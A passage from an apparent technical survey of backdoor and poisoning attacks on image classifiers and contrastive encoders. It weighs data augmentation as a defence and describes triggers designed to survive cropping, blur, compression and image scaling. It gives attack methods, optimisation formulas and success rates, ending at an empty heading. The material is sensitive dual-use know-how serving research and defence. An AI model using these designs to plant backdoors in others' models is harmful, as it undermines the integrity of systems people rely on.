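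*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 20 runs and different pairs of classes. When every target image was patched, CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, while it was 99.8% with mixup. When 10% were patched, CutMix reduced the rate from 45.6% to 7.0%, and mixup reduced it to 23.9%. CutMix again worked better than mixup, but the difference between its 14.1% here and 36% in the earlier experiment suggests that the earlier average of four runs was imprecise.

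The later study also covered two more elaborate clean-label attacks. CutMix lowered the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 65% to 15%, and mixup lowered it to 25%. For the attack whose patch appears only at test time, CutMix lowered the success rate from 60% to 10%, and mixup lowered it to 20%. Two methods that try to find and remove poisoned images were much less effective, leaving success rates of 45% to 65% across the two attacks.

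CutMix is simple to add to a training program, and the software library *BackdoorBox* (2023) includes it as a defence. However, one variant pastes the region that most influences the network's decision, and in a poisoned image that region may be the trigger. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that this can copy a complete trigger into a clean image, and proposes blending the region with the other image instead.

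Defenders can also use these augmentations to erase a backdoor that a network has already learned. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), cutout lowered a patch attack's success rate from 100% to 28%, and mixup lowered it to 68%. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024), however, reports poor results for several augmentations when the trigger is a picture blended into the image.

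### Poisoning without a trigger

Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker alters training images so that the network misclassifies a particular test image. That image carries no trigger, so these results do not measure whether a backdoor survives.

The defences ranked differently. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs with ordinary flips and crops, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. Blending four images at a time lowered success to 5%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%.

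The researchers then let the attacker prepare the poisoned images on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. The attack's success rate rose from 45% to 72% against mixup and from 5% to 55% against the four-image version. Against CutMix it fell from 75% to 60%, but with 20 runs per setting, that is a difference of only three runs and could be chance. The increases against mixup show that a defence can look much stronger when the attacker has not prepared for it. Borgnia and colleagues did not run the same test on their patch backdoor.

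### Augmenting images before relabelling them

Pal and colleagues used augmentation to change the labels that a network learns from. They first looked for a transformation that would stop a backdoored network from responding to its trigger. They trained networks with three attacks, then altered the triggered test images with one augmentation at a time, including noise, blur, rotation, flips, colour changes, cutout and crops.

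No single augmentation worked against all the attacks. Cropping to half the image and turning it upside down reduced attack success considerably, but clean accuracy fell to about 20%. The networks were trained on left-right flips but not on upside-down images, which may be one reason this combination was effective.

A transformation that ruins accuracy is of little use on images a deployed classifier has to label, but Pal and colleagues found a use for it in self-training, where a trained network labels a collection of images and a new round of training uses its most confident labels in place of the originals. If the network still responds to the trigger, it gives poisoned images the attacker's label again, and the backdoor carries over to the next round.

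To prevent this, they cropped and flipped the labelled images before the network relabelled them, then trained on the unaltered images with the new labels. They used one-fifth of CIFAR-10 as labelled images and the rest as unlabelled ones. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for a VGG-16 network.

| Attack | Share of unlabelled images poisoned | Before self-training | Ordinary self-training | Self-training with augmentation |
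|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 10% | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Coloured patch | 10% | 100 | 100 | 50.9 |
| Grey patch | 1% | 100 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Coloured patch | 1% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Clean-label patch | 25% of the target class | 99.6 | 98.6 | 44.9 |

Ordinary self-training had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the augmentation. The augmentation worked best when few of the unlabelled images contained the trigger. This is probably because, to protect accuracy, the researchers left the unlabelled images unaltered during relabelling, so triggers in them could still produce the attacker's label.

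Clean accuracy fell from about 82% to between 70% and 73%. The method cut the success rate of the two patch attacks from 100% to about 14% when training used a ResNet-18, all of CIFAR-10 as labelled data and 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Clean accuracy also fell by about 10 points in that test. CutMix did not reduce accuracy in Borgnia and colleagues' tests, though those used a different setting.

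### Triggers that cover the whole image

A crop can remove a corner patch entirely, but it removes only the edge of a global trigger. With 4-pixel padding, a crop keeps at least 77% of the original 32-by-32 image and 87% on average. The main risk to a global trigger is that the crop shifts the rest of its pattern.

The one-pixel checkerboard is unusually well suited to this, because any shift by whole pixels either preserves the pattern or swaps its light and dark squares. Of the 81 crops, 41 preserve the pattern and 40 swap the squares. A left-right flip of a 32-pixel-wide image also swaps them. After any crop and flip, the network therefore receives either the checkerboard or its negative, apart from the missing edge.

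*Checkerboard* provides recent evidence that such a trigger survives augmentation. It added the pattern before the standard spatial augmentation and reached a 95.7% success rate with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. One poisoned image out of 50,000 gave a 74.4% success rate. Training used that image once in each of 100 passes through the training set, so augmentation could turn it into many different examples of the same trigger.

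The trigger was harder for transformers to learn. On a small vision transformer trained from scratch, the attack succeeded 35.8% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.6% of the time with 100. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time then raised the success rate to 94.6%. The transformer's clean accuracy was also about 11 percentage points lower than the ResNet-18's, so it may have learned less in general from such a small set of images.

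Some global triggers do poorly with so few poisoned images. In the same comparison, a faint wave pattern succeeded 0.4% of the time with 20 images, but 92.5% of the time with 500 images and its originally published settings. The low success rate with 20 images is therefore not evidence that augmentation destroys the wave pattern.

*A Robust Attack* (Li and Gao, 2025) proposes a global trigger that moves with the picture. The attacker shifts an image several times and blends the shifted copies faintly into the original, which produces ghost outlines like those in a photograph taken with a moving camera. A crop moves the object and its ghosts together, so the distance between them stays the same.

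Under random combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, this trigger succeeded about 75% of the time. A small patch, a blended picture and a wave pattern each succeeded about 20% of the time, and a trigger that differs from image to image succeeded about 43% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about training, because Li and Gao do not make clear whether they augmented the training images, the test images or both. Their clean-label version also poisoned at least 70% of the target class, far more than the 1% of all training images that some of the other attacks poisoned.

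### Attackers who prepare for augmentation

The four-corner patch is a simple way to prepare for crops and flips. An attacker who uses faint, optimised changes can include augmentation in the optimisation. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) does this for an attack whose training images contain no visible patch. The attacker alters these images so that training on them changes the network in nearly the same way as training on patched images with the target label would.

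A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's weights. The attacker adjusts the altered images to minimise the mismatch between two gradients:

mismatch = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

Here g₁ is the gradient from the altered images and g₂ is the gradient from patched images with the target label. The mismatch is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The attacker randomly augments the images during this process, so the changes have to work on many augmented copies, not just the original.

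When the attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10 by at most 16 levels per colour value, the patch made a ResNet-18 assign images from one chosen class to another 85% of the time. The success rate fell to 25% when the attacker altered only 0.1%. The attacker knew the type of network but not its starting weights. Souri and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to choosing influential images and retraining the attacker's own network while altering them, so these figures do not show how much augmentation contributed.

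Image generators can also augment training data by creating new variants of the pictures, but they may not reproduce a faint pixel pattern. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that most existing clean-label attacks became weaker on average when training included generated variants. The success of COMBAT, an attack that uses a trained network to create its trigger, fell by 14.84%.

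An attack designed for this kind of training nearly always succeeded on small sets of object photographs and faces, but only 39.9% of the time on photographs of cars in 196 classes. The attacker did not need to know the victim's exact network, because the success rate still exceeded 70% in most cases when the attacker prepared the images with a different one.

An attacker can also use the augmentation program to implant a backdoor. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes an attacker who supplies the program and leaves the training images clean. The program implanted a backdoor through its selection of ordinary-looking augmentations, and the backdoor responded to its trigger 95.8% of the time.

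## Self-supervised learning, where augmentation is the training signal

In supervised training, labels define the task and augmentation varies the images. Self-supervised learning uses no labels. In contrastive learning, a common self-supervised method for images, the task is to recognise augmented copies of the same picture. Augmentation can therefore both damage a trigger and teach the network to ignore one that is still intact.

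### Two views of one image

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The training program makes two copies of each image, called views, and augments each at random. In a typical recipe, it crops a region covering 20% to 100% of the image and enlarges it to full size, flips half the views, changes the colours of 80% and turns 20% grey. Many recipes also blur some views. The program then adjusts the encoder to increase this quantity:

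similarity = f(t₁(x)) · f(t₂(x))

Here x is the image, t₁ and t₂ are the two random augmentations, and f gives the features, scaled to length 1. The similarity is 1 when the features match exactly. An encoder could reach 1 by giving every image the same features, so each method has a way to prevent this. SimCLR and MoCo, for example, push the features of different images apart.

If one view is grey and the other is in colour, the encoder can match them only through features that don't depend on colour. It learns to ignore flips, crops and blur in the same way. A user then needs only a few labelled images to train a small downstream classifier on the features.

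An attacker has no labels to change, but can add a trigger to unlabelled images of the target class. If the encoder then produces similar features for the trigger and that class, the downstream classifier will confuse the two, even if it was trained on clean images.

The trigger therefore usually has to appear in both views, because the encoder learns to ignore differences between them. It also can't resemble an augmentation. A colour shift survived movement and JPEG compression in supervised classifiers, but random colour changes train a contrastive encoder to ignore it.

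### A patch has to survive two crops

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a 50-by-50-pixel patch on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They pasted the patch at random positions on about 650 images of the target class, or 0.5% of the training set. They then added it to roughly 4,950 test images from other classes and counted how many the downstream classifier assigned to the target class.

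The average over ten pairs of trigger and target was 461 images (9%) with MoCo v2 and 1,442 (29%) with BYOL, compared with about 20 for clean encoders. Results varied widely between pairs, ranging with BYOL from 289 images for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask".

Saha and colleagues tested whether the trigger had to be in both views by taking one view from the poisoned image and the other from its clean original. With MoCo v2, the average count fell from 461 to 52, so the attack almost stopped working.

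Random cropping makes it hard for a corner patch to appear in both views. A 23-by-23-pixel crop of a 32-by-32 image covers about half its area and has 100 possible positions. Only one of them contains the whole of a 5-by-5 patch in the corner, so two random crops both contain the whole patch 1 time in 10,000. A patch of the same size in the centre is whole in all 100 positions.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) compared random and fixed patch positions on CIFAR-10 in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Across three contrastive methods, the attack succeeded 33% to 53% of the time with a randomly placed patch. When the patch was fixed in the lower-right corner, the attack succeeded about 11% of the time, which is chance level because their success rate includes images of the target class.

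### A trigger designed to survive augmentation

The same researchers proposed CTRL, whose trigger is a perturbation designed to resist augmentation. Like FTrojan, it strengthens two spatial frequencies in the colour channels. The pattern repeats across the whole image, so any crop contains some of it.

Their explanation of the attack assumes that the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the features of the picture x and the trigger r:

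f(x with trigger) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

With x⁺ and r⁺ as the picture and trigger in the second view, the similarity between the views is:

(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

Increasing the last term pulls the trigger's features towards those of the target class. The trigger has little influence if α is too small, but if α is too large, the trigger dominates and triggered images stop resembling the target class. In experiments that strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, the attack's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero, whereas in a supervised network it rose to about 100% and stayed there.

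The table gives CTRL's success rates in per cent at a 1% poisoning rate, with a trigger twice as strong at test time as in training.

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100, at 64 pixels | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

Making the test trigger five times as strong as the training trigger raised success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR to 99%.

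Converting a view to greyscale removes CTRL's trigger, which is confined to the colour channels. With a 20% chance of conversion for each view, both views keep their colour only 64% of the time.

Blur is a greater problem, and these experiments did not include it in their augmentation recipe. On CIFAR-10, the two frequencies correspond to waves about 4 and 2 pixels long, which even a mild blur weakens considerably. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added blur to the victim's augmentations on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) removed blur on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, and CTRL's success rate rose from 22.0% to 81.1%.

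Other training details matter too. When Sun and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 using SimCLR without blur, it succeeded only 32.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% in the original tests. They attribute the difference to their better training program, which produced an encoder that was about 90% accurate instead of 80%. That can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 with BYOL, CTRL succeeded twice as often in their tests as in the original ones.

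### When the trigger looks like an augmentation

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that imperceptible triggers made for supervised classifiers often fail on contrastive encoders. The paper's own attack assumes an attacker with unusual control, who starts with a trained encoder, knows which augmentations were used to train it, and retrains it so that triggered images have features similar to those of the target class. Random crops during the victim's training are therefore not an obstacle.

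Even so, WaNet's warp had an average success rate of only 10.9% across six pairs of training and downstream datasets. Two photo filters averaged 25.9% and 21.5%, and CTRL's trigger averaged 29.3%. A visible patch, inserted with a related method, averaged 96.9%. ISSBA, which hides a text string in each image, averaged 11.0% on an encoder trained on ImageNet.

The researchers attribute these failures to overlap between the triggers and the augmentations. They support this with a short proof about a perfectly trained encoder, which gives identical features to all augmented copies of an image:

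f(A₁(x)) = f(A₂(x)) for every pair of augmentations A₁ and A₂

If the trigger T is one of those augmentations, then f(T(x)) = f(A₁(x)), so a triggered image has the same features as a harmless augmented copy, and no downstream classifier can distinguish them.

The proof is sound, but real encoders are imperfect, and WaNet's warp is not one of SimCLR's augmentations. The researchers argue that encoders also learn to ignore changes that are similar to augmentations. As evidence, they compared a SimCLR encoder's features for warped and augmented images. The two groups overlapped heavily, and a classifier struggled to tell them apart.

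This makes overlap a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain all the results. One photo filter succeeded 73.0% of the time with one pair of datasets and 1.2% with another, although both encoders were trained with SimCLR. Some faint triggers from supervised learning also do better. Sun and colleagues tested Narcissus, the optimised noise pattern, with changes of up to 32 levels. It succeeded 73.0% of the time with SimCLR and 58.6% with BYOL, but 3.5% with SimSiam.

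The proposed remedy, an attack called INACTIVE, trains a small network to add a different faint trigger to each image. The training has three aims:

- move the triggered image away from augmented copies in hue, saturation and brightness;
- bring its features close to those of the target class;
- keep it visually similar to the original.

INACTIVE succeeded 99.1% of the time on average across the same six pairs. Without the first aim, separating the trigger from the augmentations, success fell from 98–100% to 52–68% on three downstream datasets. Dropping the second aim while training the trigger network reduced success more, to 7–23%. These results provide little evidence about attackers who can only alter the data and can't retrain the encoder.

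### Rehearsing the victim's training

A data-only attacker can instead simulate the victim's training and choose a trigger that works throughout it. Sun and colleagues express this as two linked optimisation problems, one inside the other:

choose g to maximise the average of f(t₁(g(x))) · f(t₂(y))

where f is the encoder that results from contrastive training on the poisoned data

Here g is a network that adds the trigger, x is any clean image and y is an image of the target class. The attacker alternates between two steps:

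1. Add the current trigger to some target-class images and train a stand-in encoder on the poisoned dataset, with the usual augmentations.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust g so that augmented triggered images have features closer to those of the target class.

The attacker also restarts the stand-in encoder from time to time, so that the trigger doesn't depend on one particular training run.

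The trigger changed each colour value by at most 8 levels. At a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. The attacker used SimSiam for the rehearsal, but the trigger also worked on SimCLR and BYOL. On a vision transformer, it succeeded 82.7% of the time after a rehearsal with a ResNet-34.

Rehearsal mattered most when the victim used SimSiam. Without the first step, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 17.4%. Blur almost eliminated CTRL's success but did not weaken this trigger, which succeeded 98.6% of the time without blur and 99.1% with it. The attacker had included blur in the rehearsal.

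Some of this success may come from the triggers' resemblance to the target class rather than from a backdoor. The optimised changes look like features of that class, such as tentacle-like shapes when the target is "nautilus". Chen and colleagues found that the triggers succeeded on clean CIFAR-10 encoders 80% to 90% of the time and on poisoned ones about 99% of the time, so poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, poisoning accounted for more of the success. Sun and colleagues report a rate near 10% for clean CIFAR-10 encoders, but do not make clear which trigger they tested.

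### Using the crops to link trigger and target

Other attackers use random cropping to associate the trigger with the target class. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CorruptEncoder, which pastes an object from the target class and a trigger patch onto an unrelated background. If one crop contains only part of the object and the other contains the trigger without the object, training pulls the two crops' features together.

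The attacker arranges the picture to make this as likely as possible:

p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds, for s from 0 to S

p₁ is the chance that a crop of width s falls inside the object, and p₂ is the chance that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. S is the largest possible crop width. The best layout puts the object in a corner of a background about twice the object's width or height, with the trigger at the centre of the remaining space.

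This seems to contradict Saha and colleagues' finding that a trigger in one view hardly works. The results probably differ because both views in their test came from the same picture and could show the target object, so the encoder could match them without the trigger. In CorruptEncoder's pictures, the view with the trigger doesn't show the object, and the trigger is the only consistent clue to what the other view contains.

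Noisy Alignment, the attack by Chen and colleagues, replaces the background with a complete picture of something else. A poisoned image might show a dog beside a panda with a patch on it. When one crop contains the dog and the other contains the patched panda, the encoder is trained to give the patched panda the features of a dog, so it learns to ignore the panda.

The mathematics behind this splits the features of the triggered picture into a part of length a in the target's direction and a remainder v at right angles to it:

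similarity = a / √(a² + |v|²)

The similarity increases when a grows or when v, which contains the panda features the encoder still detects, shrinks. The table gives percentage success rates on ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images per attack.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class images | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CTRL | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
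| CorruptEncoder | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Bi-level trigger | 45.1 | 77.6 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

Rankings like this one depend heavily on the set-up. In CorruptEncoder's own ImageNet-100 test, also with MoCo v2, a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning, CorruptEncoder succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary patch attack. Results varied widely across Saha and colleagues' ten pairs of target class and trigger, which suggests that the choice of pair could explain much of the disagreement.

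Noisy Alignment also works on encoders that learn from captioned pictures, such as CLIP and SigLIP. The caption replaces the second view, so the attacker pairs triggered pictures with captions that describe the target class. After further training on poisoned data, a pretrained CLIP model responded to the trigger 100% of the time and a SigLIP model 99.0%. Buying expired image domains is not enough for this attack, because the attacker must control the captions as well as the pictures.

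### Does strong augmentation protect an encoder?

Weakening augmentation makes attacks that exploit cropping less effective, so strong augmentation does not protect encoders in general. The table gives results in per cent, using MoCo v2 for CorruptEncoder and the default set-up for Noisy Alignment.

| Attack | Augmentation | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | Standard | 89.9 | 61.2 |
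| CorruptEncoder | Random crops only | 69.3 | 44.7 |
| CorruptEncoder | Everything except random crops | 2.0 | 31.1 |
| CorruptEncoder | Two crops close together | 0.9 | 56.3 |
| Noisy Alignment | Standard | 82.3 | 66.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | Crops of at least 80% of the image | 0.5 | 42.9 |
| Noisy Alignment | No random crops | 0.9 | 36.1 |

Defenders can stop both attacks by making the crops milder, but the encoder then learns much less about ordinary pictures. Accuracy falls least when the second crop comes from a slightly enlarged area around the first, so that the two views rarely separate the trigger from the object. In the CorruptEncoder experiments, this defense lowered accuracy by about 5 points. It should be less effective against a trigger that covers the whole image, since both views would still contain it, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

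Strong augmentation therefore stops particular triggers but does not protect the encoder in general. Blur defeats CTRL, but not a trigger that the attacker optimised to survive blur. Random crops defeat a corner patch but make composite pictures effective. Augmentation still makes the attack harder, because the attacker now has to simulate a training run to design a faint trigger, and people can notice a composite picture more easily.

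Changing the training task may offer more protection. Saha and colleagues' patch had almost no effect on two older methods that don't compare views, but those encoders were only about 20% accurate. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, was about 64% accurate. The patch sent only 82 test images to its target class on average. But the researchers had retrained that whole network on clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor.

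## How triggers are made to survive processing

Attackers who expect their images to be processed can train the network on altered copies of the trigger, choose a trigger that common processing barely changes, or use the processing itself to produce the trigger. These approaches require different amounts of control over the victim's training, and some work much better than others when the images go through processing that the attacker did not plan for.

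### Training on altered triggers

A corner patch stops working after a flip or a small shrink because the network has learned it in only one place. In their study of trigger location, Li and colleagues tried altering the trigger during training in the ways that a defender might alter it at test time. Ordinary backdoor training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss over clean and poisoned images. Their version also averages over the alterations:

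minimise over w: E_θ [ average of L(C(x; w), y) over the clean images and the altered poisoned images T_θ(x) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the classifier C gives image x a label other than y. T_θ is a transformation with random settings θ, such as how much to shrink the image and where to place it, and E_θ is the average over those settings. The attacker limits the range of each setting, so the network learns the trigger only within those ranges.

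Training on every possible alteration would take too long, so Li and colleagues altered each poisoned image using one random setting. They flipped images at random, then applied ShrinkPad, shrinking them by at most 4 pixels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after this training, for VGG-19 and then ResNet-34.

| Attack | No change | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
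| Opaque corner square | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Corner square at 20% opacity | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.5 |
| Clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger | 86.0 / 96.4 | 86.3 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 97.4 | 90.9 / 98.7 |

With ordinary training, none of these attacks had succeeded more than 5% of the time under ShrinkPad-4. Saliency maps show that they now worked because the network had learned to find the patch in its new positions. In shrunken images, the pixels that most influenced the output lay on the patch rather than on the pictured object.

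When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than 4 pixels, the maximum used in training, the success rates of all three attacks fell sharply. A defender who knows or guesses the attacker's maximum can therefore shrink images further, though this also reduces accuracy on clean images.

Varied triggers also require more poisoned images. On VGG-19, the clean-label attack's success on unprocessed images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, and it kept falling as Li and colleagues widened the range of alterations. They poisoned about 12,500 training images for the opaque square but only 1,250 for the clean-label attack. If the program is equally likely to shrink an image by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 pixels, each of the 25 placements of an image shrunk by 4 pixels appears in about 1 of every 125 poisoned images. Ignoring flips, the opaque square then gets about 100 examples of each placement and the clean-label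 attack about 10.

Jiang and colleagues criticise this approach for needing a poisoning rate of 25% and for failing against alterations the attacker did not consider. The results support the second objection better than the first. Li and colleagues also used 25% for the ordinary patch attack, so that figure isn't a minimum, and their clean-label attack survived ShrinkPad-4 with only 2.5% of the training set poisoned.

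### When the alteration becomes a trigger

ShrinkPad leaves a black border around the image. If only the poisoned training images had such borders, the network could learn the border as a trigger. ShrinkPad would then add a working trigger to every test image, and the attack could reach a 100% success rate whether or not the patch had survived.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues also flipped, shrank and padded the clean training images when they tested the attacks against these defences. The border then appeared with every label, so it did not help predict any of them.

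The basic method doesn't require control of training, because an attacker who controls only the data could alter each poisoned image before releasing it. But this attacker usually can't add borders to the victim's clean images, so the network might assign any image with a black border to the target class. This could make the backdoor easier to notice.

### Adding compressed copies

Attackers can prepare for compression in the same way. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, assumed that the victim hires the attacker to train the network. They disturbed one spatial frequency at a time to find which most affected a clean network's accuracy, then overwrote those frequencies with fixed values in the poisoned images.

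This made the trigger easy to learn. On ImageNet with 1% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 54% to 57% for triggers at randomly chosen frequencies. It was also fragile. On CIFAR-10, JPEG at a level the researchers call 20% compression cut its success rate to almost zero. An autoencoder, a network that condenses an image and then reconstructs it, had a similar effect.

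Hammoud and Ghanem then trained the network on compressed copies of the poisoned images. The attack now succeeded more than 80% of the time even beyond 25% compression, where clean accuracy had dropped by 10%. They describe this as embedding several versions of the backdoor in one network.

Those versions have to share a limited number of poisoned images. The table shows success rates (%) on unprocessed CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18 trained with different kinds of altered copies.

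| Poisoning rate | No altered copies | JPEG copies | Autoencoder copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72.3 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 99.4 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| 3% | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.5 |

Preparing for both kinds of processing almost eliminated the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.2% (100 images), while at 3% the loss was about one percentage point. The JPEG test used a network trained on JPEG copies, so it provides no evidence about processing the attacker had not expected.

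### Matching the features of compressed images

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, added a further requirement. Their method, called feature-consistency training, rewards the network for treating a triggered image and its compressed copy alike internally:

loss = L(x_b) + L(x_c) + α × distance( F(x_b), F(x_c) )

Here x_b is the triggered image and x_c is its compressed copy. L is low when the network gives the image the target label. F is the output of the network's last one or two layers, and α sets the weight of the last term. The researchers chose late layers because early ones respond more strongly to the fine detail that compression changes. Only someone who controls training can add such a term to the loss.

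The compressed copies were JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP (a newer web format) files, with JPEG and WebP at quality 50. The table compares an ordinary backdoor with the new method, in per cent.

| Trigger and dataset | Ordinary attack, JPEG | New method, JPEG | New method, JPEG 2000 | New method, WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Visible logo, CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
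| Noise, faces | 11.5 | 81.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Visible logo, faces | 96.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 99.1 |

The noise trigger improved the most, because JPEG had nearly disabled it. The logo trigger worked most of the time without any preparation. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about one point, to 83.4%.

The attack did not need many compressed copies. Adding 300 to 1,000 uncompressed poisoned images raised the noise trigger's success rate after JPEG compression to 75% on CIFAR-10, and adding 600 raised it to 95%.

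The method carried over only partly to codecs the attacker had not used. When the network was trained with JPEG copies alone, the noise trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 68% of the time after JPEG 2000 and 72% after WebP. On faces, the figures were 66% and 69%. These rates are well below those of a network trained on all three codecs, but far above the 4% to 15% of the ordinary attack.

The experiment does not show how much of this success came from the noise. In the training set that Xue and colleagues describe, every compressed image had the trigger, so compression alone predicted the target label. The researchers do not report how often the network assigned compressed images without the trigger to the target class, and some of the 98% could therefore be a response to compression itself. This is less of a concern for Hammoud and Ghanem's attack, because their network still classified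 most compressed clean images correctly.

Xue and colleagues did not compare their method with simply adding compressed copies to the training set. Hammoud and Ghanem's results suggest that the copies alone may account for much of the trigger's resistance to compression.

### A colour shift that most processing preserves

Training on altered triggers prepares the network for particular kinds of processing. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that many kinds of processing leave nearly intact, which requires no control of training. The colour shift of Jiang and colleagues, which did best of nine triggers under ShrinkPad and JPEG, adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

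p′ = p + t, where t = (t₁, t₂, t₃)

The three numbers shift the pixel's coordinates in a colour space, a system for describing colours. The researchers mainly report results for LUV, which has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. Cropping or flipping the image doesn't change the shift. Blurring and downscaling also preserve it, because if every pixel moves by t, so does the average of any group of pixels.

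The remaining problem is to find a shift that the network learns easily but that still looks natural. The attacker has no access to the victim's network, so Jiang and colleagues trained a stand-in for a few passes over the data and used it to score each candidate:

score(t) = loss of the stand-in on images shifted by t + penalty(t)

A lower score is better. The penalty applies when the shifted images differ too much from the originals on PSNR, SSIM (which compares local structure) or LPIPS (which compares the features that a neural network extracts).

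The search used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate shifts move through the space of possible colours at once. Each candidate moves partly towards its own best shift so far and partly towards the best shift across all candidates. A shift within the naturalness limits always ranks above one that breaks them.

The search took 1.8 hours for CIFAR-10 and 3.8 hours for ImageNet. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but fell from 71.7% to 69.1% on ImageNet.

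Jiang and colleagues credit the search with some of the trigger's robustness. But the search scores a shift only by how easily the stand-in learns it, without accounting for compression, shrinking or other processing. Randomly chosen shifts also succeeded 84% to 92% of the time on unprocessed images from four datasets. The shift's uniformity is therefore a more likely reason for its survival, although the researchers did not test random shifts after processing.

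The trigger is vulnerable to processing that changes colour. Adding a random colour shift to each test image made attack success vary widely over 50 trials. It dropped when the shift opposed the trigger, and otherwise stayed high or rose.

Randomly changing hue and saturation by up to 30% during training weakened the attack only moderately, lowering its success rate from 97.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100. Unlike a contrastive encoder, the victim's network learned from the attacker's labels, so training still taught it to detect the shift.

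### Pictures that change when software resizes them

Resizing can put a trigger into an image that did not visibly contain one. Image-scaling attacks exploit software that shrinks a picture by keeping only one pixel from each area. Reducing a picture from 224×224 to 32×32 pixels this way keeps 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the entire small picture, while the large one looks almost normal.

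The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of a picture that looks like a sheep to people but becomes a wolf when the software shrinks it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the training data or the network.

*Decamouflage* (2020) applies image-scaling attacks to backdoors in face recognition. The attacker submits a picture that looks like the system's administrator and is labeled with the administrator's name. Resizing turns it into a picture containing the trigger, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the administrator. This has the same effect as changing a label, but anyone who checks the original picture against its label finds nothing wrong. At test time, the trigger works without a scaling attack.

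Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, found that backdoors worked just as well when an image-scaling attack hid the trigger. The methods then available for detecting scaling attacks did not reliably find their manipulations.

This attack depends on the victim resizing the picture to a particular resolution, so unexpected processing easily disrupts it. If the software averages each 7-by-7 area instead of keeping one pixel, the hidden picture contributes only 1/49 of the result. Shifting the large picture by one pixel before resizing would make the software keep different pixels and discard the hidden ones.

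### Compression as the trigger

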